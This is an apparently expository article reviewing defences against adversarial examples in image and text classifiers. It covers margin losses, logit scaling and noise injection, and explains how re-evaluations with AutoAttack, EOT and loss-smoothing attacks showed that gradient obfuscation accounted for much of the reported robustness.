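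*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested both losses with AutoAttack. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255, with Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for comparison. The cross-entropy and logit-ratio columns give accuracy under AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. The logit-ratio version targets each wrong class in turn.

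| Network | Unaltered | Claimed | Cross-entropy PGD | Logit-ratio PGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| MMC | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| MMC with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

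When networks were trained with either loss but without adversarial training, almost every picture had an adversarial example within the budget. PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered the MMC network's accuracy by only four percentage points, but PGD with the logit ratio lowered it to zero, so most of the network's apparent robustness came from the attacker's choice of loss. Tramèr and colleagues also broke the MMC defence, and they list it as a case where the attacker needed a different objective and a different way to optimise that objective.

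People often run the Square attack to check whether a gradient attack has failed. In the Square column, accuracy is 33.91% and 35.82%, slightly higher than the developers had claimed, so a tester who ran only this attack would have wrongly concluded that both claims held.

The evidence is weaker still for contrastive losses without adversarial training. Wang and colleagues reported higher accuracy than for an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, but they tested only with FGSM at a budget of 0.01, less than a third of 8/255. Mustafa and colleagues' network kept 67.7% accuracy under FGSM at three times that budget, but AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of a network trained with the same loss to 0.28%. Higher accuracy under FGSM is therefore very weak evidence that adversarial examples have become rarer.

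### Changing the confidence of the outputs

Other defences act on the logits or on the confidence that the softmax computes from them. There are four common methods:

- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a lower one. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 91% for the true class and 1% for each of the others. The cross-entropy is then lowest when the true logit exceeds the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, whereas with ordinary labels a larger gap always gives a lower loss.
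- Logit squeezing adds a penalty proportional to ‖logits‖², which keeps all the logits small.
- Logit pairing adds a penalty on the squared difference between two pictures' logits. In the adversarial version, the pair is a picture and its attacked copy.
- Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. A T below 1 makes the network more confident, and a T above 1 makes it less so.

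Like rescaling the linear classifier, temperature scaling after training changes no labels. The other three methods act during training, so they can move the boundary, but none of them measures its distance from the training pictures. As with the large-margin loss, a network can reach a logit gap of 4.5 by flattening its scores around those pictures instead of moving the boundary. Adversarial logit pairing also depends on the attack used in training. If that attack fails to find a harmful change, the two sets of logits already match and the penalty has no effect.

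Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) note in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that label smoothing, logit squeezing and related methods usually keep the logits small. They add that critics, including Engstrom and colleagues in 2018, have suspected that the reported gains come from gradient obfuscation.

### How very large logits hide the gradient

Large logits hide gradients in a simpler way. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

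(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ,

where zᵢ is now the logit of class i and pᵢ the network's confidence in it. When the network is almost certain of the correct class y, p_y − 1 and all the other pᵢ are almost zero. A very small gradient is no problem for an L-infinity attack, which uses only the sign of each component. But computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵ and round anything smaller to zero.

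Take two classes with a logit gap of 10, and multiply the logits by 5 or by 20:

| Logit gap | Confidence in the wrong class | What remains of the gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Both terms |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | Only the wrong class's term, because p_y rounds to 1 |
| 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | Nothing |

In the last row, every component of the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD never moves the image from its starting point. The attacker can fix this by dividing the logits by 20 before computing the loss, which doesn't change any predicted label.

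Large logits make a cross-entropy attack useless as a test, whether or not the network is robust. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. The gradient was zero for almost every input value, and PGD achieved very little until they divided the logits by a constant. In their main tests at a budget of 0.031, the network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 40.22% under AutoAttack. The network was therefore fairly robust, and its developers' claim of 43.17% was only slightly too high.

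AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss avoids the problem. For a correctly classified picture, it is

−(z_y − z₍₂₎) / (z_y − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the second- and third-highest logits. A factor of 20 in the logits cancels out.

### Confidence in text classifiers

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in text classifiers. Their attacks replace words or characters and use the network's confidence to judge which replacements are promising. If confidence is always about 99.97%, even a useful replacement hardly changes it, so the attack has little to guide it.

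Their main experiments used DeBERTa, a language model they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They attacked it with TextFooler, which swaps words for similar ones. They then repeated the attack using a recalibrated copy of the network. To make this copy, an attacker chooses the temperature T at which the network's confidence best fits a set of labelled reviews. The attacker then searches for adversarial examples on the copy and tests them on the original network.

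| Network | Unaltered | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96% | 17.82% | |
| The same network with its confidence raised | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 88.56% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% |

The network in the second row labels every text as the first-row network does, so all the apparent improvement came from misleading the attack. DDi adversarial training, a published method that had shown promising results on images, produces extremely confident networks. Raina and colleagues traced this confidence to one step, which rescales the gradients used to update the weights. Adding that step to ordinary training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 47.22%, and recalibration removed nearly all of the gain. A developer could therefore produce this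 effect by accident and report it in good faith as an improvement.

Very low confidence can also make an attack less effective. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until the network's average confidence was 50.00007%, accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters, rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. Ordinary recalibration lowered it only to 31.52%. They then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best, and accuracy fell to 21.98%. Testers of a defence that softens the outputs should therefore try several temperatures or use a loss that rescaling does not affect.

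Raina and colleagues also found that training at a high temperature made a network more robust, even when they recalibrated it before attacking it. They divided the logits by 200 during training. Accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% without the high temperature, and accuracy under DeepWordBug was 35.18%, compared with 21.11%. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by one point. The gain also appeared when they combined the method with several kinds of adversarial training, but not for an attack that the network had already seen in training.

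They attribute the improvement to a high training temperature, which they say pushes the logits farther apart and makes the label harder to change. This explanation has the same gap as the argument for feature separation, because larger logits help only if the input's influence on them does not grow by as much. They leave a rigorous account to future work. The improvement may still be real, but the evidence comes from attacks that use rules of thumb to search for word and character changes, and a better search might reduce the improvement.

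### Combining these losses with adversarial training

The feature losses don't limit how far an attack can move a picture's features, but adversarial training could. If the loss also pulls the features of attacked pictures towards the correct centre, a wide separation between centres becomes useful. The limit applies only to changes that the training attack finds.

Under 50-step PGD at 8/255, Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks reached 55.0% accuracy with the MMC loss and 53.9% with cross-entropy. At 16/255, the figures were 27.7% and 21.5%. AutoAttack later reduced the 55.0% to 43.48%, slightly below the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network. Croce and Hein did not test the cross-entropy network from the same experiment, so we can't tell whether the MMC loss helped. Pang and colleagues also trained networks on targeted attacks, which aim at a chosen wrong class. When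 the attack budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the cross-entropy network's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 16.0%, but the MMC network's fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%, which suggests gradient masking.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, but in Mustafa and colleagues' combination it raised accuracy from 90.45% to 91.89%. This may be because the attacks used in training were too weak to make the task much harder.

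A more recent attempt is *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025). For each picture, the training program finds the picture of another class whose logits are closest. If z is the picture's logit vector and z_n the neighbour's, it replaces z with

(1 − λ z·z_n / ‖z‖²) z,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Singh and colleagues describe this as removing the part of z that points towards the neighbour. In fact the formula multiplies all the logits by a single number. If z·z_n is half of ‖z‖² and λ is 0.4, for example, every logit shrinks by a fifth. They prove that the correction lowers the last layer's contribution to K, and present this as a reason for greater robustness. But the logit margin shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio D/K does not improve.

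The correction may instead help because it acts as a separate temperature for each picture, lowering the model's confidence on correctly classified pictures that resemble another class. Their loss then stays higher, so they have more influence on training. Singh and colleagues report consistent gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and describe their results as competitive with leading forms of adversarial training.

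Classes can also share useful features, which is a reason not to separate them completely. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied features of this kind, such as wheels, which help to distinguish cars and trucks from frogs but not from each other. For each class, they measured how much each feature contributed to the logit on attacked pictures, then compared the classes. In a network trained for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, the overlap between classes was greatest around the 108th pass, when robust accuracy on test pictures also peaked. Both then declined, although robust accuracy on the training pictures kept improving. On one picture of a car, the best version of the network used the whole car, including the wheels, while the final version relied on the roof and misclassified the attacked picture.

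This is mostly a correlation, and memorising the training pictures might by itself cause a network to lose both robustness and shared features. Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a proof for a simplified model of the data. If they are right, the MMC loss has a disadvantage, because it places the centre for cars as far from the centre for trucks as from the centre for frogs.

Wei and colleagues use shared features to explain why softer labels help adversarial training. The best-known way to get such labels is distillation, in which the network learns partly from the true label and partly from the confidences of a teacher network. They cite a 2021 result by Chen and colleagues in which this kind of training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. In their own experiment with distillation, the overlap between classes changed little between the best and the final version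 of the network. A teacher's confidences can reflect that a car looks somewhat like a truck, whereas ordinary label smoothing gives trucks and frogs the same 1%, so the result is better evidence for distillation than for label smoothing.

Fakorede and colleagues, by contrast, made the outputs sharper. During adversarial training, they rewarded a large gap between the network's confidence in the true class and its confidence in the others, but only on attacked pictures that it already classified correctly. They report higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses differences between logits rather than the cross-entropy gradient. If teachers' softer labels and these sharper outputs can both improve adversarial training, the overall level of confidence probably does not explain the improvement.

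## How is noise added to a classifier's features, and what is it meant to do?

A network with feature noise adds new random values to its activations or weights at every run. Its confidence for the same picture therefore varies between runs, and sometimes its label does too, whereas a network trained with any of the losses above always gives the same output for the same picture. Developers hoped that training with this noise would teach a network to tolerate small internal changes, including those an attacker causes. Some also hoped that random gradients would mislead the attacker.

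### Fixed noise in every layer

In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) put a noise layer before every convolution, the operation that scans a picture for local patterns. The noise layer adds an independent, normally distributed value to each number that passes through. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they set the standard deviation by hand to 0.2 at the input and 0.1 inside the network. Their method, random self-ensemble (RSE), classifies a picture by running the network several times with fresh noise, adding up its confidence in each class and returning the class with the highest total. About ten runs were enough for good accuracy.

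The network must also be trained with noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise to an ordinary network only at test time, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to about 20%. Training with noise minimises the average loss of single noisy runs, which is never lower than the loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction. For example, if two runs give the true class confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, their average loss is 0.40, while the loss at the average confidence of 0.7 is 0.36. Reducing the average loss therefore limits the ensemble's loss. This explains why RSE stays accurate on ordinary pictures, but not why it would resist attacks.

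Their argument for robustness uses a second-order expansion. For small noise with standard deviation σ,

average loss ≈ loss without noise + (σ²/2) · Tr(H),

where Tr(H) adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each noise value. Liu and colleagues treat Tr(H) as a stand-in for the loss's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input, and conclude that training with noise keeps this rate low. But second derivatives measure curvature, not slope. For a linear two-class classifier with noise on its input, Tr(H) is p(1 − p)‖w‖₂², where p is the confidence in the correct class. This does penalise large weights, but at a score of 6 the factor p(1 − p) is about a hundred times smaller than at the boundary. A network can therefore escape most of the penalty by becoming more confident.

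Liu and colleagues said openly that the noise at test time was also meant "to perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks". They tested RSE with the Carlini–Wagner attack, adapted to the random procedure. This attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change to the input. It balances that size against the attack's success, and a constant c sets the weight given to success. At c = 0.03, RSE kept 86.06% accuracy and an undefended network 8.93%. At c = 0.2, the figures were 34.75% and 2.19%. These gains are large, but later results with PGD were less favourable, with 40% accuracy for RSE on CIFAR-10.

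### Learned noise and why it shrinks

That 40% appears in Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, who wanted to avoid setting the noise by hand for each layer. In parametric noise injection (PNI), every value v in a layer becomes

v + α·η,

where η is random noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's own values, and α is a coefficient that the network learns during training. With α = 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the normal variation in the layer. Rakin and colleagues tried adding noise to the input, the activations and the weights, and made the weights their default.

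Ordinary training drives α almost to zero. In a ResNet-20, α started at 0.25 and ended between 0.001 and 0.009 in every layer, and PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. α shrinks because noise raises the average cross-entropy loss, so gradient descent can lower the loss by removing the noise. For example, with two classes, a picture with a score of 3 has a loss of 0.049. If noise moves the score to 1 or 5 with equal probability, the average loss rises to 0.160.

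Rakin and colleagues therefore combined PNI with PGD adversarial training and left the noise on while generating the attacks. Training then kept some of the noise, mostly in the first five layers, where α ended between 0.049 and 0.771. In the other fifteen layers, α was at most 0.033. They explain this as a trade-off in which more noise strengthens the defence but reduces ordinary accuracy. But noise also weakens the attack used in training, because the attack follows a single noisy gradient at each step. A weaker attack and a more robust network both lower the training loss, so the noise could have remained for either reason.

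They also tested the trained networks with the noise switched off. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Adversarial training alone | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

In six of the seven architectures tested, the PNI network with its noise turned off was less robust than a network with adversarial training alone. Rakin and colleagues maintain that PNI works as a regulariser that produces a better network, but in that case one would expect some of the improvement to remain without the noise. PNI made no difference to the average L2 change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed in the widest ResNet-20, which was 1.97, but raised it from 2.39 to 2.63 in a ResNet-18.

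Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, objected that PNI's noise still tends towards zero as training continues. Their design adds noise to the activations after each convolution, and gives every element of a layer's output its own learned standard deviation θ. Training alternates between two steps. The program first updates the network's weights with the noise strengths fixed, then updates the noise strengths with the weights fixed. To keep θ from collapsing, the loss includes the term

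−γ √θ / τ,

which rewards larger noise. The slope of √θ is 5 at θ = 0.01 but only 0.5 at θ = 1, so the push is strongest where the noise is about to vanish. The constant γ sets the size of the reward, and τ grows during training so that the reward fades and the network can settle. The program also resets any θ that falls below a fixed minimum. The final noise level therefore depends partly on constants that the developers chose, as it did in RSE.

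Learn2Perturb also uses PGD adversarial training. Jeddi and colleagues say that random noise improves robustness by making the attacker's optimisation harder. But a harder optimisation would raise measured accuracy under attack even if the network had just as many adversarial examples.

### Noise just before the last layer

Later designs dropped adversarial training and added the noise to the penultimate layer, whose features go straight into the final linear classifier. *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced SE-SNN, which is designed to encourage high variability in the activations. Its loss rewards the entropy of the noise, a measure of how spread out it is, according to *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2021). If the noise is normally distributed, doubling its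 standard deviation adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the entropy of each feature. Rewarding entropy therefore works against the shrinking of the noise seen in PNI. A 2022 design, MFDV-SNN, rewards the variance of each feature directly.

Both rewards depend on the absolute size of the noise, but the noise's effect on the classifier depends on its size relative to the features. As with the prototype conformity loss, a network can therefore increase the reward by scaling up the features and the noise together, unless something else in the design limits the features.

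Eustratiadis and colleagues' own design, weight-covariance alignment (WCA), also adds noise to the penultimate layer. In the earlier designs, the noise in one feature is independent of the noise in the others. In WCA it can be correlated, and the network learns the correlations. With two classes, the score is

h(x) = w·(f(x) + z) + b,

where f(x) is the vector of features, w and b are the weights and bias of the last layer, and z is normally distributed noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix holds the variance of each feature's noise and the covariance of each pair. To keep Σ valid during training, the program learns a triangular matrix L, sets Σ = LLᵀ, and obtains z by multiplying L by a vector of independent random numbers.

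The noise changes the score by w·z, which has variance wᵀΣw. Correlation can increase this variance without making any single feature noisier. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1 and noise of variance 1. If the two noise values are independent, the score has a variance of 2. If both features receive the same random value, their effects always add, and the variance is 4. Independent noise could achieve the same effect only if the weights lay along a single feature, which would restrict where the network can put its decision boundary.

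The loss for a ten-class problem is

L_C − (ln w₁ᵀΣw₁ + … + ln w₁₀ᵀΣw₁₀) + λ · (penalty on size).

L_C is the usual classification loss. The logarithms reward noise that has a large effect on each class's logit, and wᵢ is the vector of last-layer weights for class i. Training could increase this reward without limit by enlarging the weights or the noise, so the third part is an L2 penalty on both. A 2020 preprint also rewarded the entropy of the noise, but the version published at the machine learning conference ICML dropped that term. WCA trains only on unaltered pictures.

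### What the WCA theorem proves

Eustratiadis and colleagues derive their loss from a theorem about two classes. Let m be the noise-free score of a correctly classified picture, counted as positive on the correct side, and let s = √(wᵀΣw) be the standard deviation of the score. The score is normally distributed, so the probability of an error on the unaltered picture is Φ(−m/s). If no permitted change can move the noise-free score by more than Δ, the probability of an error under attack is at most Φ((Δ − m)/s). The slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so an attack can raise the probability of an error by at most

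Δ / √(2π wᵀΣw).

A larger wᵀΣw makes this bound smaller, which is why the loss rewards it. The proof is sound, but the theorem limits only the difference between two error rates, and that difference can shrink because the error on unaltered pictures grows. Take a picture with a noise-free score of 2 and an attack that can move the score by 3:

| Standard deviation of the score | Error, unaltered | Error, attacked | Rise | Bound |
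|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the attack makes little difference because the classifier is already close to guessing. The attacked picture's average score is −1 in every row, so more noise can bring the error under attack down towards one half but never below it.

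Noise only does harm on a picture where the attack could not have fooled the noise-free classifier. If the attack can move the score by 1 instead of 3, the noise-free classifier is always right. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 makes it wrong in 25% of runs on the unaltered picture and 37% on the attacked one.

A similar limit holds for ten classes. The noise passes through a linear layer, so the difference between two logits is normally distributed around its noise-free value. If the noisy network classifies a picture correctly in more than half of its runs, the true class must also have the highest logit without noise. The noisy network can therefore classify a picture correctly in most runs under every permitted change only if the noise-free network also classifies it correctly under every permitted change. Averaging the logits over very many runs gives the noise-free network's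 logits.

Eustratiadis and colleagues tested the theorem on linear support vector machines that separate handwritten zeros from ones. In a linear model, Δ is ε times the L1 norm of the weights. The test is fair because PGD finds the best possible attack on such a model. The bound held at every attack strength, and correlated noise gave better accuracy under attack than independent noise. The test did not compare these classifiers with one that has no noise.

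### Scaling the features up against the noise

In a deep network, the theorem's weak point is Δ, which the WCA loss neither measures nor limits. The L2 penalty applies to the last layer and the noise, but not to the layers that compute f(x), so the network can make its features larger. If it multiplies them by ten in the example above, with b = 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the noise-free score rises from 2 to 20, and the error on the unaltered picture drops from 0.25 to about 10⁻¹¹. But the attack can now move the score by 30 instead of 3, so the error under attack is 0.9996. The bound still holds, but its value is now 3.99, which is too large to rule out any error rate.

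Ordinary training favours this solution because it lowers the classification loss without reducing the reward for noise. WCA's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that something like this happened. It classified 93.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.3% for the same architecture without a defence. The noise hardly ever changes the label of an unaltered picture, so it must be small compared with most scores. For a score of 2 to give the wrong label in only 1% of runs, the noise's standard deviation can be at most 0.86. With that much noise, an attack that lowers the score by 3 still succeeds in 88% of runs.

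### What the developers measured

Eustratiadis and colleagues compared WCA with earlier defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They took most of the figures for other defences from earlier papers, so the architectures and attacks vary.

| Defence | Where the noise enters | Adversarial training | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | Before every convolution | No | 87.5% | 40.0% |
| PNI | Weights | Yes | 87.2% | 49.4% |
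| Learn2Perturb | After every convolution | Yes | 85.3% | 56.1% |
| WCA, independent noise | Penultimate layer | No | 93.1% | 55.9% |
| WCA, correlated noise | Penultimate layer | No | 93.2% | 71.4% |

They list SE-SNN at 92.3% on unaltered pictures and 74.3% under FGSM, where WCA scored 77.6%. The 2020 preprint had reported 84.4% on unaltered pictures and 72.1% under PGD for WCA, so the published version gained nearly nine points on unaltered pictures with almost no loss of robust accuracy. The MFDV-SNN paper later reported 79.2% under an attack with EOT. That is higher than the 73.71% of the best network on RobustBench, but it is the paper's own measurement, not an AutoAttack result.

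The attack on WCA took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, and averaged 50 noisy gradients per step. Eustratiadis and colleagues chose 50 because accuracy stopped falling at about 40 gradients. With a single gradient per step, accuracy was 75.1%, so averaging lowered it by less than four points.

If WCA's accuracy under the worst attack were 71.4%, its noise-free network would have to be robust too. When an attacker can fool the noise-free network on a picture, the noisy network classifies the attacked picture correctly at most half the time. For the noisy network to reach 71.4%, the noise-free network would therefore have to withstand every permitted change on at least 42.8% of the test pictures. Madry and colleagues' network needed PGD training to reach 44.04% on RobustBench, so it would be remarkable if WCA came this close by training only on unaltered pictures. A tester could check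 this by switching off the noise and running AutoAttack.

Two control experiments also make it hard to attribute the 71.4% accuracy under PGD to the noise. In one, the classifier averaged the logits of ten runs before choosing a label, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by about 3.2. Accuracy fell only to 68.8%. Either the noise-free network is itself robust, or something other than the noise is making PGD less effective. Very large logits could do this, since the loss does not limit how large the features grow, but Eustratiadis and colleagues do not report the size of the logits.

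In the other experiment, they trained a network without noise, froze its weights and then trained only the noise. This raised accuracy under PGD to 41.6%, compared with 3.9% for the undefended network, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 93.1%. Like any ordinary network, the frozen one presumably has adversarial examples for nearly every picture. Noise too weak to affect the classification of unaltered pictures is unlikely to correct it for so many attacked ones, unless the attacks barely cross the decision boundary. More likely, the noise kept PGD from finding good adversarial examples. Testing the noisy network on adversarial examples made for the frozen one would have settled this, as the same kind of test did for stochastic activation pruning, but the paper does not include it.

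Eustratiadis and colleagues also trained WCA on attacked pictures, and its accuracy under PGD was 70.4%, slightly lower than when they trained it without attacked pictures. They present this as an advantage, because WCA does not need the extra computation that training on attacks requires. But, as with k-winners-take-all, the attacks used in training may have been ineffective.

### Why the developers denied obfuscation

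Rakin et al. and Eustratiadis et al. both checked their defences for the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients listed by Athalye et al. They reported that FGSM was weaker than PGD, that attacks succeeded more often with a larger budget, and that an attack with an effectively unlimited budget reduced accuracy to zero.

Rakin and colleagues added two arguments. First, accuracy under PGD levelled off after about 40 steps and fell no further by 100, with PNI still ahead of adversarial training. They reasoned that if random gradients had caused the gain, more steps should eventually have broken the defence. Stochastic activation pruning is a counterexample, since thousands of noisy steps had not broken it either. Second, they generated adversarial examples on a PNI network and on an adversarially trained one, and used each set to attack the other network. Accuracy was about 75% in both directions,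 which they took as evidence that PNI doesn't weaken attacks. This argument is better, because an attack weakened by noise should transfer poorly, but both sets transferred so badly that a moderate difference in quality might not have shown. They conceded that PNI may involve some obfuscation, and denied only that random gradients were the main cause of the gain.

To check for the random-search sign, Athalye and colleagues describe a test that uses random search to look for adversarial examples on pictures where the gradient attack has failed. Neither group ran this test. Rakin and colleagues argued that it did not apply, because PGD could break PNI at larger budgets. Eustratiadis and colleagues instead chose 100 pictures on which FGSM had succeeded and tried 1,000 random changes on each. Accuracy was 98%, which confirms that random changes are weaker than FGSM on pictures where FGSM works.

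To show that black-box attacks were weaker than white-box ones, Eustratiadis and colleagues used an attack that may change one to five pixels by any amount. WCA kept 90.8% accuracy when the attacker could change one pixel and 64.3% with five. These changes follow a different limit from PGD's, so the comparison reveals little about the gradients. The paper also has a comparison under the same limit, between the Square attack and PGD with 100 random restarts:

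| L-infinity budget | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 73.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 56.4% |
| Square | 51.7% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 44.3% |

At 8/255, Square lowered accuracy by over 20 points more than PGD did, so the developers' own results for WCA show one of the five warning signs. Accuracy under PGD also follows a strange pattern, dropping by 20 points at the smallest budget and then hardly changing as the budget grows sixteenfold. If these figures reflected input margins, about a fifth of the pictures would lie within 1/255 of the boundary and almost none between 1/255 and 16/255.

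The Square figures may be unreliable, because a single unlucky run may have counted as a successful attack. Square also did better than PGD on the undefended network at 1/255, leaving 32.9% accuracy compared with 45.3%, which is unusual and may point to a fault in the set-up. But if Square's result at 8/255 is valid, WCA's robust accuracy there is at most 49.0%. A noisy classifier could in principle reach that accuracy even if its noise-free network had no robustness.

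## What happened when noise defences were attacked again?

In 2022, two groups tested noise defences again with better gradient estimates. Both attacked parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds learned amounts of noise to an adversarially trained network. In both tests, PNI lost much of the accuracy it had kept under ordinary PGD.

### PNI and its noise-free twin

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs from 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Every network had adversarial training, and all but one at each budget also had PNI. They then ran ten steps of PGD with five restarts, first with one noisy gradient per step and then with EOT, averaging 25. These are the results at 4/255 for the noise-free network and four of the five PNI designs:

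| Where the noise enters | Unaltered | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | (unchanged) |
| Weights, one noise level per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weights, one level per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weights, one level per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Activations, one level per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Under ordinary PGD, PNI's default design (the second row) seems to add almost ten percentage points to the accuracy of the network without noise. With EOT, it scores more than six points below that network. EOT makes no difference to the noise-free network, because all 25 gradients are identical.

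The noise-free twin is the right comparison because adversarial training alone makes a network fairly robust. The twin has the same architecture, data and adversarial training, so the difference between the two networks measures what the noise adds. Comparing against an undefended network would make 44.50% look like a success for the noise, because PGD would reduce that network's accuracy to almost zero.

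Turning off the noise in a network trained with Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) doesn't measure how much PNI improves on training without noise, because the network's weights have adapted to the noise. In Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-20, turning off the noise lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, but PNI was only 6.8 points more accurate than the same network trained separately without noise, even under an attack that didn't use expectation over transformation (EOT).

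Popovic and colleagues repeated the comparison at 2/255 and with a transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. All sixteen PNI networks were less accurate than their twins under PGD with EOT and more accurate on unaltered pictures. The noise may have weakened the attacks used in training, which would explain both results, because weaker adversarial training usually reduces ordinary accuracy less and gives less robustness. Popovic and colleagues did not test this explanation.

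The attack had to combine averaging with several steps. Against DeiT-S at 4/255, FGSM with EOT left the default PNI network at 41.56% and its twin at 39.98%, so a tester who used only this one-step attack would still have preferred the noise. (EOT averaged only five gradients here, because the full ImageNet data set takes so much computation.)

Five restarts also give a noisy network five chances to make an accidental error, which might partly explain why it did worse than the twin. The restarts can't explain the fall from 60.60% to 44.50%, because the attack used five in both cases.

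Popovic and colleagues present PNI as a defence that passes all five checks for obfuscated gradients but still depends on obfuscation. They relied on the results in Rakin and colleagues' paper and did not repeat the checks on their own networks. Rakin and colleagues had skipped the random-search test, so PNI had strictly passed only four of the five. Even so, passing the checks does not rule out obfuscation. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, but warn that even this may miss some cases.

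### Smoothing a rough loss surface

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues attacked their own defence, weight-covariance alignment (WCA), the year after publishing it. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), they plotted how the loss changes as one alters a picture slightly in two directions. The surface was jagged for WCA, PNI, Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN, and smooth for nine leading RobustBench networks plotted for comparison. They argue that noise defences leave the surface rough even after EOT, which makes it hard for PGD to find adversarial examples.

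EOT averages over the network's noise at a single input. If the average loss is itself rough, EOT gives an accurate slope that is useless a short distance away. Suppose that the average loss along a harmful direction is

u + 0.01 sin(1000u),

where u is the distance moved. The loss rises steadily apart from ripples of height 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000u), which swings between −9 and 11. At about 47% of positions the slope is negative. Even with unlimited EOT samples, an attacker who follows its sign goes the wrong way almost half the time.

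The remedy is to average the slope over a small neighbourhood. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the current picture, computes the gradient at each of these nearby points and takes the mean. In the example, σ = 0.005 reduces the ripple in the slope from 10 to about 0.00004, which leaves a slope of almost exactly 1. Mathematicians call this kind of smoothing a Weierstrass transform. For a noisy classifier, Eustratiadis and colleagues combine it with EOT:

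(1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(x + ηᵢ, rᵢⱼ),

where f is the loss, the m values ηᵢ are the attacker's random changes to the picture, and rᵢⱼ is the network's own noise, drawn n times at each nearby point. The nearby points can lie outside the perturbation budget, because the attacker uses them only to choose a direction. The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD.

They set m and n to 16 and attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

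| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

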